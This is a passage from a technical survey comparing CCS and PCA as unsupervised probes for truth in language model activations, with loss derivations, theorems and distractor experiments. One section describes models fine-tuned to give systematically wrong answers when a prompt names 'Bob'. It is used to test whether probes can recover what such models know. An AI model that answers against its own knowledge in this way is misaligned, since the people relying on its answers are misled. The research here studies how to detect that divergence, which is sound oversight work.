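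Looking for high variance only helps if truth varies a lot. Schouten and Bloem expect it to, because of the way contrast pairs are made, especially when the researcher reads the activation at the answer, where the two texts differ. CCS and PCA would then succeed for the same reason, since both tend towards prominent directions and the pairs make truth prominent.

But the overlap doesn't prove that CCS imitates the top-component method, because Schouten and Bloem compared the probes with the principal components of the activations, whereas the top-component method uses those of the contrast differences. The variance of the activations along a direction is $E[m^2] + E[g^2]$, so a probe that favors high-variance directions could pick one with large midpoints and small gaps. The consistency loss discourages this, and may matter more on data where truth is less prominent. The ablation can't show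 whether it does, because it included only datasets on which CCS already performed well.

### A loss with a dial between PCA and CCS

If CCS and PCA differ mainly in how they treat the midpoint, it should be possible to move from one to the other by changing a single weight. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, built a loss that does this. For a direction of length one, it is

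$$L_{\text{MD}} = \lambda\,\sigma_m^2 - (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_d^2, \qquad \sigma_m^2 = E[(X+Y)^2], \quad \sigma_d^2 = E[(X-Y)^2]$$

They call it the midpoint-displacement loss. The first term penalizes large midpoints, the second rewards large gaps, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight.

They argue that CCS strikes a balance of this kind because the sigmoid is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. Scores of 2 and −2 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Scores of 8 and 4 are just as far apart but give 0.9997 and 0.98. A large midpoint puts both scores on the same flat part of the curve, where even a wide gap hardly separates the probabilities. CCS is trained on probabilities, so it has to keep the midpoint small as well as make the gap large.

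At $\lambda = 0$, the loss depends only on the gap and is the same as the loss of the top-component method. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it reduces to $2E[XY]$, so minimizing it maximizes only the last term of Belrose's decomposition. One version of Schouten and Bloem's method has the same objective. Near $\lambda = 1$, the loss depends almost entirely on the midpoint.

Fry and colleagues tested the loss on IMDB, Amazon, BoolQ, RTE and AG News, with 600 training and 400 test examples from each. They used UnifiedQA (a smaller version than in the original experiment), DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and probed UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder separately. They set $\lambda$ in two ways. The first maximized the cosine similarity with 20 CCS probes, to see how closely the new loss could imitate CCS. The second maximized accuracy on the training examples, which requires labels, so this method is not unsupervised. The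 table gives average test accuracy in percent over the five datasets.

| Activations | CCS | PCA | New loss, matched to CCS | New loss, tuned for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6 | 73.8 | 69.0 | 74.1 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1 | 75.3 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 86.1 | 78.6 | 87.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| Mean | 71.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 75.6 |

PCA beats CCS by about two points here, roughly the reverse of the original result, although CCS clearly wins on the UnifiedQA decoder. The matched version has nearly the same accuracy as CCS in every row. Its direction is also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to the CCS probes. Separate CCS runs average only 0.78 with each other, so 0.63 is fairly close to the practical maximum.

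The tuned version scores 4.5 points higher than CCS, but most of that gain comes from behaving like PCA. About four fifths of it comes from three of the 20 combinations of dataset and activations: BoolQ on the UnifiedQA encoder, and BoolQ and AG News on DeBERTa. The search chose $\lambda = 0$ in all three, and PCA scores within half a point of the tuned loss on each. On DeBERTa's AG News activations, both reach 82.5% while CCS scores 50%. The tuned loss is best understood as a way of using labels to choose between something like PCA and something like CCS.

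The values of $\lambda$ that best imitated CCS were all at least 0.9, and most were above 0.97, so the midpoint had at least nine times the weight of the gap. In the final experiments, Fry and colleagues searched only values from 0.9 upwards, after every early trial had ended up in that range.

The consistency loss, which penalizes the midpoint, can change the direction a great deal while hardly changing how many answers are right. Fry and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the ablation, in which this loss was nearly dispensable, because they matched directions while the ablation mainly compared accuracies. Schouten and Bloem's measurements fit this too. Their probes trained with both losses lay further from the top components than those trained with the confidence loss alone, but had nearly the same accuracy.

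### Different directions, similar answers

The CCS and PCA directions are quite far apart, even though the two methods have similar accuracies. Fry and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.17 between the directions, ranging from 0.07 on DeBERTa to 0.24 on the UnifiedQA encoder. Random directions averaged 0.02, so the CCS and PCA directions are somewhat similar.

On IMDB with DeBERTa, the CCS and PCA directions had an average cosine similarity below 0.06, which puts them about 87 degrees apart. Yet CCS was 95.5% accurate and PCA 95.0%, so they can disagree on at most 9.5% of the reviews (4.5% + 5.0%).

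Two directions can give the same answers even when their cosine similarity is low. Suppose the first entry of every contrast difference is 1 or −1, depending on the right answer, and the second is a random number between −0.01 and 0.01. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 10)$ have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. But the weight on the second entry changes a score by at most 0.1, too little to change its sign, so both directions always give the same answer. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the contrast differences barely vary along many directions. Weight on those directions lowers the cosine similarity without changing the answers.

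Redundancy can also explain why two methods sort the questions in nearly the same way despite a low cosine similarity between their directions. If two entries both record the right answer, a probe could use either one and get the same result, even though the two directions are perpendicular. The published similarities don't show which explanation applies to DeBERTa.

Fry and colleagues concluded that no particular loss is essential and, like Emmons, credited the success of CCS to its paired training data. They also advised against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. For BoolQ on UnifiedQA, the encoder probe gave more extreme outputs than the decoder probe, whose outputs clustered around 0.5, but the encoder probe was right 52.3% of the time and the decoder probe 97.8%. A confident probe can therefore be inaccurate, even though the confidence loss helps in training. This fits Schouten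 and Bloem's view that the confidence loss helps mainly through the direction it leads to.

To find out whether two methods give the same answers, one has to count the answers, as Fry and colleagues suggested for future work. Farquhar and colleagues did so a month later for CCS and PCA. They compared the observed agreement with the rate expected from two classifiers whose errors are independent. Such classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, the expected rate is

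$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If their errors were independent, two binary classifiers that are each 90% accurate would be expected to agree on 82% of examples, and two that are each 70% accurate on 58%. The actual agreement, averaged over ten CCS seeds, was higher than the expected rate in every case tested.

The comparison with independent classifiers is a weak test, because some questions are harder than others and two methods that read the same activations will tend to fail on the same hard ones, even if they work on quite different principles. A supervised probe and CCS, for example, might well agree more often than independent classifiers would. The agreement rates are what one would expect if the consistency loss adds little, but they would be more informative if compared with the agreement between two separate CCS runs, which share a loss and differ only in their starting points.

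### What the losses allow

If CCS and PCA often end up with the same answers, it is natural to ask whether the CCS loss could at least have ruled out some wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the form of the probe, it rules out none. Their first theorem concerns any feature $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q_i$. The feature could be whether a review is positive, but it could just as well be whether the review has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

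$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The consistency loss of this probe is

$$\left[\,h(q_i) - \left(1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right)\right]^2 = \left[\,h(q_i) - h(q_i)\,\right]^2 = 0$$

The confidence loss is $\min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2$, which is also zero, because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1 and so one of the two numbers is 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's prediction is

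$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))\,\right] = h(q_i)$$

A probe that sorts reviews by their number of letters achieves the same lowest possible loss as one that sorts them by sentiment.

The second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities. It says that any probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers without changing its loss. The proof rests on one operation. Wherever the probe gives an unwanted answer, replace both of its probabilities, $p(x_i^+)$ and $p(x_i^-)$, by one minus their value. This reverses the answer. The sum of the two probabilities was off from one by some amount, and it is now off by the same amount in the other direction, so the squared consistency loss stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric confidence loss,

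$$\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-),\, 1 - p(x_i^+),\, 1 - p(x_i^-)\}^2,$$

and the replacement only reorders the four numbers inside the braces.

These results weaken the original argument for CCS, which was that few features other than truth would satisfy its conditions. But as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems prove only that the rival probes exist, not that the kind of probe used in practice can express them or that training would find them.

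A linear probe would have difficulty sorting reviews by whether their number of letters is even or odd. That number is the same for both members of a contrast pair. If it affects both activations equally, it moves their midpoint but leaves the gap between them unchanged, so it cannot influence the answer. The probe would need something in the activations that combines the count with the final word, such as a quantity that is high when the count is even and the final word is "positive", or when the count is odd and the final word is "negative". Sentiment has to meet the same requirement, but computing whether "positive" fits the review is much more useful for predicting text than relating the final word to the number of letters.

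With few training examples, however, this obstacle nearly disappears. With one prompt template, 600 questions produce 1,200 activations, each with 4,096 entries in GPT-J. When there are more entries than activations, small accidental differences between texts are normally enough for a linear probe to fit almost any division of the training questions into two groups and bring the loss as close to zero as desired. Most of these probes would be useless on new questions. CCS does much better than that in practice, so a low loss alone can't explain which direction it finds. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the choice to biases in training, which depend on the prompt, the model and the optimizer, and which favour the most prominent feature. Schouten and Bloem measured one such bias, towards directions with high variance, and PCA's only objective is to maximize variance.

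## When do CCS and PCA give different answers?

CCS and PCA disagree when the contrast differences vary most along a direction that breaks the consistency rule. An invented example with three directions shows how this can happen. Scores along the directions are independent and average zero.

The first direction records truth. The true member of each pair scores 2 and the false member scores −2. The second direction records the topic of the review, which is the same for both members, so both score 3 or both score −3. The third is a one-sided nuisance, along which the first member scores 5 or −5 and the second always scores 0. Review length would behave like this if it affected the activations of texts ending in "positive" but not "negative". Centring can't remove the nuisance, because its scores already average zero.

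The contrast difference is 4 or −4 along the truth direction, 0 along the topic direction, and 5 or −5 along the nuisance direction, so the variances are 16, 0 and 25. PCA picks the nuisance direction because it has the largest variance, so it separates the reviews by length and gets half of them right. K-means has the same problem, because the two tightest clusters are also split along the nuisance direction.

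For CCS, take a probe with no bias and the symmetric confidence loss. Scores of 2 and −2 become probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119, which add up to one. Scores of 5 and 0 become 0.993 and 0.5, which don't. The total losses are

$$\text{truth: } (0.881 + 0.119 - 1)^2 + 0.119^2 \approx 0.014$$

$$\text{nuisance: } (0.993 + 0.5 - 1)^2 + 0.007^2 \approx 0.243$$

and the same calculation gives about 0.82 for topic. CCS can also change the length of $\theta$, which multiplies all the scores by the same factor. The last column of the table gives the lowest loss each direction can reach that way.

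| Direction | Scores of the pair | Variance of the difference | CCS loss at length one | Lowest CCS loss at any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2, −2 or −2, 2 | 16 | 0.014 | approaches 0 |
| Topic | 3, 3 or −3, −3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| Nuisance | 5, 0 or −5, 0 | 25 | 0.243 | 0.125 |

The nuisance direction can't bring the CCS loss below 0.125, because the second member's probability stays at 0.5 whatever the length. CCS therefore selects the truth direction, although the data vary less along it.

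A trained probe would probably mix the three directions. With weights $t$ on truth, $u$ on topic and $n$ on the nuisance, the loss can approach zero only if the two members of every pair fall on opposite sides of zero, which requires $2|t| > 3|u| + 5|n|$. Every answer is correct under a weaker condition, $4|t| > 5|n|$. Many different directions would therefore let the CCS loss approach zero here, and all of them would classify every review correctly.

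### One token later

Schouten and Bloem found a real case of this kind. They trained separate probes on the activations at the answer and at the full stop that follows it, again using Llama-2-7b, with 30 seeds for CCS. The table shows accuracy in percent on the three datasets where the choice of token mattered most.

| Dataset | CCS median, answer | PCA, answer | CCS median, full stop | PCA, full stop | Best later component, full stop |
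|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 94 (fourth) |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 97 (second) |
| Amazon | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 92 (second) |

CCS and PCA are equally accurate on activations from the answer token. One token later, PCA's top component is close to chance, while all 30 CCS seeds reach at least 92% accuracy on each dataset. PCA does find an accurate direction there, but it is the second or fourth component, and identifying it would require labels.

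PCA came within seven points of the median CCS probe on each of the six other datasets that Schouten and Bloem tested at the full stop. Both scored 99% on the Spanish–English translations. Over all nine datasets, PCA averaged 69% at the full stop and the median CCS probe averaged 84%. At the answer, the averages were 82% for PCA and 84% for the median CCS probe.

Schouten and Bloem suggest that PCA probably found a direction with high overall variance, but do not identify what it encodes. The direction need not be one-sided like the nuisance in the example. PCA might do worse at the full stop because by then the model is preparing to predict the next sentence, so the activations also contain much that has little to do with the answer.

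PCA may have scored 19 points below CCS on T0 for a similar reason. For each encoder-decoder model, Burns and colleagues used activations from whichever part generally gave the lower CCS loss, and T0 was the only one for which they used the decoder. Fry and colleagues also found that PCA did worse than CCS on UnifiedQA's decoder but not on its encoder. Two cases are too few to establish a rule about decoders, but they suggest that which method does better depends on where in the model the activations come from.

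### Measuring consistency against variance

If PCA fails because a direction varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the contrast, one remedy is to subtract that unrelated variance. Schouten and Bloem do this by comparing the variance of the difference, $\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)$, with $E[X^2] + E[Y^2]$, its value if the two members' scores were uncorrelated. Any excess must come from pairs whose scores tend to have opposite signs.

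They make the comparison in two ways. Difference-relative contrast (DRC) subtracts one quantity from the other, which leaves only the last term of the variance decomposition, $-2E[XY]$. Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) divides one by the other. Both put truth first in the invented example:

| Direction | $\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)$ | $E[X^2]+E[Y^2]$ | Difference (DRC) | Ratio (RRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
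| Truth | 16 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Topic | 0 | 18 | −18 | 0 |
| Nuisance | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1 |

The nuisance has the largest variance, but no more than two unrelated scores would produce.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the method has to search every direction at once. Let the rows of the matrix $\mathbf{X}^+$ be the centred activations of the first members and those of $\mathbf{X}^-$ the activations of the second members. DRC then solves

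$$-\left(\mathbf{X}^{+\top}\mathbf{X}^- + \mathbf{X}^{-\top}\mathbf{X}^+\right)\theta = \nu\,\theta$$

A direction $\theta$ that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of the matrix in front of it, meaning that multiplying $\theta$ by the matrix only rescales or reverses it, and $\nu$ is its eigenvalue. Among directions of length one, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue maximizes $-2E[XY]$. In the example, the eigenvalues divided by the number of questions are the 8, −18 and 0 in the table. Like PCA, this method needs no training run or random start.

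A probe can be used to tell true activations from false ones, or to shift an activation so that the model treats a true statement as false. The best direction for each use can differ if truth is correlated with some other feature. Schouten and Bloem expected the sums $X+Y$ to help find the first direction and the differences $X-Y$ the second. Both versions gave the same set of eigenvectors in opposite order, so their method cannot separate the two uses.

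An earlier variant of CCS has almost the same objective. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, proposed that the two activations of a pair should be mirror images of each other. Reflecting $\tilde{\phi}(x^-)$ in the plane perpendicular to $\theta$ gives $\tilde{\phi}(x^-) - 2Y\theta$. The squared distance from there to $\tilde{\phi}(x^+)$ is

$$\left\|\tilde{\phi}(x^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x^-) + 2Y\theta\right\|^2 = \left\|\tilde{\phi}(x^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x^-)\right\|^2 + 4Y(X - Y) + 4Y^2$$

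The last two terms add up to $4XY$, and the first doesn't depend on $\theta$, so making the activations mirror images means making $XY$ as negative as possible, as DRC does. This derivation uses the squared distance, but Schouten and colleagues used the distance itself, so their variant is closely related but not identical to DRC. They reported that it converged more stably than CCS and otherwise performed similarly.

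DRC and RRC repair PCA's failure at the full stop. DRC scores 93% on comparisons, 99% on cities and 93% on Amazon, and RRC scores 94%, 99% and 93%. The means over all nine datasets show the same thing:

| Token | CCS median | PCA | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 84.0 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
| Full stop | 83.6 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 83.7 |

This comparison isolates consistency better than most, because DRC differs from PCA only in leaving out $E[X^2] + E[Y^2]$. DRC has no sigmoid, bias or gradient descent, so none of these can explain why it succeeds where PCA fails. The remaining explanation is the tendency of the two members of a pair to score on opposite sides of zero. On these three datasets, at one layer of one model, a consistency condition therefore adds something to the contrast pairs, although the benefit doesn't require CCS's particular loss.

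RRC's ratio ignores scale, so a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get a perfect value of 2 by accident. This may be why RRC reached only 73% at the answer on SNLI (statements about a picture), compared with 82% for DRC and 86% for the median CCS probe.

### When the wrong feature is consistent too

The consistency term helps only against nuisance features that violate consistency. Suppose we add a fourth direction to the example, sentiment, along which one member of each pair scores 3 and the other −3, regardless of which is true. These scores satisfy consistency. The difference has a variance of 36, the DRC value is 18, and the CCS loss at length one is only 0.002, so PCA, DRC and CCS at that length all rank sentiment above truth. If the length is unconstrained, the CCS losses for sentiment and truth both approach zero, and the objective no longer separates them.

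Sentiment seems to be such a feature in COPA, a dataset about cause and effect. Each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and one member of the contrast pair ends in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2". In many questions one option is pleasant and the other unpleasant, so the two members differ in sentiment as well as truth.

Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the most extreme scores along DRC's first direction. In one, a host served dinner, and the option that the guests went hungry scored 3.2, while the option that they were gracious scored −2.3. In another, a man cut into a long line, and the option of confronting him scored 2.3, while the option of smiling at him scored −2.9. The unpleasant option scored higher in both cases, although it is the less plausible effect in the first and the more plausible one in the second. Options that didn't clearly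 differ in sentiment scored close to zero. For example, after someone pushed the gas pedal, the car accelerating scored 0.04 and its door opening scored 0.33.

DRC's first direction classified COPA's answers with 53% accuracy and its second with 70%. PCA was similar, with 54% for its first component and 71% for its second. The median CCS probe reached 55%, and the best of 30 seeds reached 68%. The model seems to represent which option is right, but sentiment is more prominent, so all three methods usually miss the correct direction.

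The eigenvalues can reveal this problem without labels. On Amazon, DRC's first eigenvalue is clearly larger than the rest, as it should be if the pairs differ in only one important way. On COPA, two stand out. On SNLI, they are spread more evenly, a pattern Schouten and Bloem found on the datasets where CCS was less reliable. But a second large eigenvalue only indicates another candidate for truth. Someone still has to read examples or use labels to find out which candidate is truth.

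### Random words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately created rival features. In their first experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Both members of a pair got the same word, so the word can affect the contrast difference only if the model combines it with the answer.

Suppose a direction in the activations has the value 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and 0 for the other two combinations. Its mean is 0.5 for the "positive" texts and 0.5 for the "negative" texts. After centring, a "Banana" pair scores 0.5 and −0.5, and a "Shed" pair scores −0.5 and 0.5. The scores in each pair are perfectly consistent, and the direction sorts the questions by word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* gives this explanation and cites evidence that models represent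 such combinations (this one is called "exclusive or").

CCS therefore has no principled reason to reject these words. In the experiments, what it learned often changed from one seed to the next, more than with PCA or k-means. These are the results for Chinchilla:

| Distractor | Dataset | PCA and k-means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | IMDB | Followed the word | Split by seed, many following the word |
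| Random word | DBpedia | Mostly found the right topic | Split between topic and word |
| Stated opinion | IMDB | Followed the opinion | Followed the opinion |
| Implied opinion | DBpedia | Mostly found the right topic | Almost half followed the opinion |

On IMDB, CCS, PCA and k-means all fell to chance accuracy at judging the reviews. Many CCS seeds instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews with 100% accuracy. On DBpedia, the correct choice happened to account for the most variance and the word for the second most, which favoured PCA and k-means. CCS can find either feature, so its performance relative to PCA depends on which feature is more prominent.

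In the second experiment, a fictional expert, Alice, stated a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion about each review before the answer. All three methods predicted her opinion accurately but predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly. Farquhar and colleagues found the same result at every layer of Chinchilla they examined. In the instruction-tuned T5, stating her opinion once did not produce this result, but repeating it several times in the prompt did, although CCS still varied more between seeds.

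Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe that predicts Alice's opinion might only detect whether the final "positive" or "negative" repeats the word attributed to her, rather than a representation of her beliefs. Both features have opposite values for the two members of a pair, so either would satisfy CCS.

### An opinion that has to be inferred

The third experiment removed the obvious verbal cue. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice identified the topic of a text. In the modified version, she always answered wrongly when the topic was "company", because she disliked capitalism. The final question did not include her answer, so the model would have to infer it. Farquhar and colleagues made half the texts about companies and used only the other half to choose the probe's sign. A probe that followed Alice would be wrong on the company texts and right on the rest.

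Almost half the CCS probes did this, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. CCS did well on the other topics, so it had not failed in general. PCA and k-means kept high accuracy on the company texts, but a plot of the first three principal components showed four clusters, which could be divided by topic choice or by Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that PCA and k-means were also sensitive to the change, even though their accuracy did not show it.

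The CCS result does not hold for every model. On the instruction-tuned T5, accuracy stayed high with both prompts. On the ordinary T5, CCS scored about 60% on other topics and much better on company texts under both prompts, apparently because it had mostly learned to recognize companies. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the experiment on the much smaller Mistral-7B and found no CCS probe that followed Alice. PCA got every company text right with the modified prompt. A plausible reason is that the smaller model represents Alice's implied opinion less prominently.

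In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) produced a similar conflict by fine-tuning 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, models prompted with "Bob" are trained to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. A useful probe should find the correct answer even when the model is about to give Bob's answer.

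Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how much it closed the performance gap between a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts (0%) and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts (100%). When they trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, CCS and PCA each recovered 54% of the gap. When they trained on both characters' questions together, CCS recovered 15% and PCA 36%, and PCA did better on nine of the 11 datasets compared.

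The mixed training set is the more realistic test of an unsupervised method, because someone without labels can't know which contexts to trust. It also means a method could find the answer the model is about to give instead of the truth. That answer matches the truth for Alice and differs from it for Bob, but in both cases it marks one member of the contrast pair as true and the other as false, so CCS cannot use consistency to rule it out. This would explain why CCS performs poorly here, but not why PCA does better. Both methods used Alice's labels to choose the sign, so the real unsupervised task would be even harder.

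Even ordinary instructions in the prompt can make CCS and PCA differ in accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a plain prompt and with two that asked for careful, literal answers. The careful prompts improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* tested Mistral-7B on a similar dataset, CommonClaim, and reports 66% accuracy for both CCS and PCA with the plain prompt. Asking for literal answers raised accuracy to 73% for CCS and 79% for PCA.

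### Removing the distraction first

Changing the search method does little against a consistent rival, but a researcher can try to remove the rival before the search. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes a way to do this without labels, called cluster normalization. It has three steps:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Sort the averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
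3. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the activations of the first members, and do the same separately for the second members.

The averaging is meant to keep the subtraction from removing truth. One member of each pair is true and the other false, so the effect of truth should largely cancel in the average, while the effect of a word that appears in both members remains. The clusters should then separate "Banana" from "Shed" and not true from false. In the numerical example above, every "Banana" pair has the values 1 and 0, so subtracting the means of the "Banana" cluster leaves 0 and 0. This removes the combination of word and answer, but truth still varies within the cluster.

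On IMDB with Mistral-7B, the method gave these accuracies in percent, averaged over 50 probe fits:

| Distractor | Method | Standard normalization | Cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 |
| Random word | PCA | 51 | 81 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 |

With random words, both methods rise from near chance after clustering, and PCA ends up four points ahead. With Alice's opinion, PCA leads by 12 points under standard normalization, but CCS leads by eight after clustering. A comparison of CCS and PCA on the same model and reviews can therefore favor either method, depending on a preprocessing step that is not part of either method's objective.

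CCS's low score with standard normalization also has a different cause on Mistral than on Chinchilla. Only a few of the Mistral probes followed Alice's opinion, and most were near chance at classifying the reviews' sentiment, so most had found neither.

Cluster normalization usually helped on the five other models tested, but less against Alice's opinion than against random words. On Phi-2, it made the probes more susceptible to her opinion. It also barely reduced the differences between prompts on CommonClaim, which had no inserted distractor to remove. A supervised probe reached 94% and 85% on the two tasks in the table, 13 and 8 points above the better unsupervised method.

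In a later test, however, cluster normalization did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* used school mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a line in which a professor endorsed the answer from one of the two, chosen at random. With Llama 3.1 8B, the added line lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points.

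The same experiments included political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, the predictions of both CCS and PCA matched political leaning better. Of all the methods tested, only ensembles that combined many principal components did not show this pattern. These ensembles can use components after the first, which is where truth was represented in COPA and at the full stop.

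## How much do CCS results depend on the random seed?

Two CCS runs on the same activations can produce different probes if they start from different random weights, a source of variation that PCA lacks. This hardly affects accuracy on easy datasets, but on harder ones, one run's probe can be right 90% of the time and another's only half the time, so a comparison with PCA depends on which CCS run the researcher reports.

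### Why the starting point matters

Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps until the loss stops falling. If the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, every start leads to the same lowest value. The CCS loss isn't convex, as Mallen and colleagues note. If a CCS probe has a loss near zero, flipping the signs of its weights and bias gives a second probe with a loss near zero. The probe halfway between them has weights and bias of zero, so it outputs 0.5 for every text and has a loss of 0.25. If the loss were convex, the halfway probe's loss could be no higher than the average of the other two, which is near zero.

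A probe and its reverse give the same two groups, so this pair of solutions does no harm once someone has chosen the sign. The trouble starts when different features have their own low-loss solutions. Take two directions from the invented example in the previous section. Along the truth direction, the true member of each pair scores 2 and the false member −2. Along the sentiment direction, one member scores 3 and the other −3, regardless of which is true. Let the probe put weight $t$ on truth and $u$ on sentiment, with no bias. The true member then scores $2t + 3u$ in half the pairs and $2t - 3u$ in the other half, and the false member always has the opposite score. The two probabilities always add up to one, so only the confidence loss remains:

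$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-|2t+3u|)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-|2t-3u|)^2$$

Let $t$ be the probe's weight on truth and $u$ its weight on sentiment. When $2|t| = 3|u|$, half the pairs score zero and the loss can't fall below 0.125. These points form a ridge in the loss, with a valley on either side. If training starts where $2|t|$ is larger, plain gradient descent increases the weight on truth and shrinks the weight on sentiment, and the probe reaches 100% accuracy. If it starts where $3|u|$ is larger, which happens for about 63% of random starts, the probe learns sentiment and is right half the time.

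PCA would return the sentiment direction every time, because the contrast differences vary more along it. The variance has only one local maximum, ignoring sign, because tilting any lower component towards the top one increases the variance. The exception is an exact tie between the top two components, which is very unlikely in real data.

K-means starts randomly and can settle on a poor division, but with two well-separated clusters, most starts lead to the same boundary. Farquhar and colleagues found that k-means and PCA varied less between seeds than CCS did on layer 30 of Chinchilla. Bimodal search, which also runs gradient descent from random directions, is closer to CCS in how much it varies between seeds.

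### Ten runs, one result

To deal with variation between seeds, Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Mallen and colleagues called this best practice and also used ten runs. They replaced the original optimizer with L-BFGS, partly to make the results more reproducible, and in early experiments found no significant difference in performance between the optimizers.

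In the invented example, keeping the lowest-loss probe from ten runs makes CCS stable but not accurate. Sentiment has the larger scores, so with enough training a sentiment probe reaches a lower loss than a truth probe. Ten random starts include at least one sentiment probe more than 99.99% of the time, so the rule would almost always return a probe with 50% accuracy, although the average seed gets 69%. If truth had the larger scores instead, the rule would almost always return a perfect probe, while the average seed would get 81%. The rule thus makes CCS behave more like PCA, which also favours the more prominent feature.

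The 71.2% that Burns and colleagues report for CCS comes only from the selected run in each set of ten, so it doesn't show how much the runs differ. To find out how stable the whole procedure is, someone would have to repeat the set of ten several times and compare the selected runs.

Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of their probes in each setting. Otherwise, readers could not have seen that some seeds followed a distractor and others followed the topic. They also noticed that on IMDB with Chinchilla, CCS varied less between seeds when trained on one prompt template than on several.

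Results from every seed show how CCS performs when it is trained once. The published recipe trains it ten times and keeps the run with the lowest loss, so measuring the recipe's performance requires reporting that run. Farquhar and colleagues' 50 runs would be enough to test the recipe five times.

They also trained CCS without weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every step. The original code used a small amount of it, and Roger reports in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that removing it somewhat lowered accuracy, so turning it off may have hurt CCS.

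### Which datasets are unstable?

Schouten and Bloem give the clearest figures for data without inserted distractors. The table shows the mean accuracy of CCS in percent over 30 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. The ent_bank dataset is about which statements follow from others.

| Dataset | Answer token | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 (0) | 91 (0) |
| Translations | 99 (0) | 100 (1) |
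| Cities | 99 (0) | 99 (0) |
| Amazon | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
| IMDB | 87 (0) | 87 (7) |
| ent_bank | 79 (10) | 82 (16) |
| SNLI | 71 (14) | 85 (6) |
| COPA | 59 (6) | 48 (2) |
| RTE | 54 (6) | 54 (7) |

The seed makes no visible difference on cities and Amazon at either token, but it makes a large difference on ent_bank and SNLI. The standard deviation can be misleading here, because the accuracies may not be scattered evenly around the mean. On ent_bank at the full stop, the mean is 82% and the standard deviation is 16 points. Those are exactly the figures we would get if four fifths of the seeds reached 90% and the rest were at 50%. The real distribution is unknown, but a mixture of good probes and failures is more plausible than a smooth spread, because one standard deviation above the mean is already 98%.

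Probes can have a small spread across seeds and still be wrong. For example, COPA at the full stop has a deviation of only 2, but its mean is 48%.

Schouten and Bloem also report CCS scores for the worst, median and best seeds. On SNLI at the answer token, these are 49%, 86% and 90%, compared with 77% for PCA. On ent_bank at the full stop, they are 48%, 93% and 94%, compared with 86% for PCA. In both cases, the median seed scores higher than PCA and the worst seed scores far lower.

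The means and ranges can't all describe the same runs. For ent_bank at the answer token, the mean is 79%, but the worst seed in the range scored 84%. Either the two sets of figures come from different runs or one contains an error, so the exact spread on ent_bank is uncertain.

The comparison with PCA also depends on whether CCS accuracy is summarized by the median or the mean over seeds. At the answer token, CCS leads PCA by an average of 1.8 points over the nine datasets with the median, but by only 0.1 points with the mean. At the full stop, CCS is far ahead with either.

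Schouten and Bloem attribute the instability to datasets that do not isolate a single contrasting feature. If the two members of a pair consistently differ in both truth and something else, the CCS loss has several minima to which training can converge. As evidence, they report that one eigenvalue stands out on the stable datasets but not on the unstable ones.

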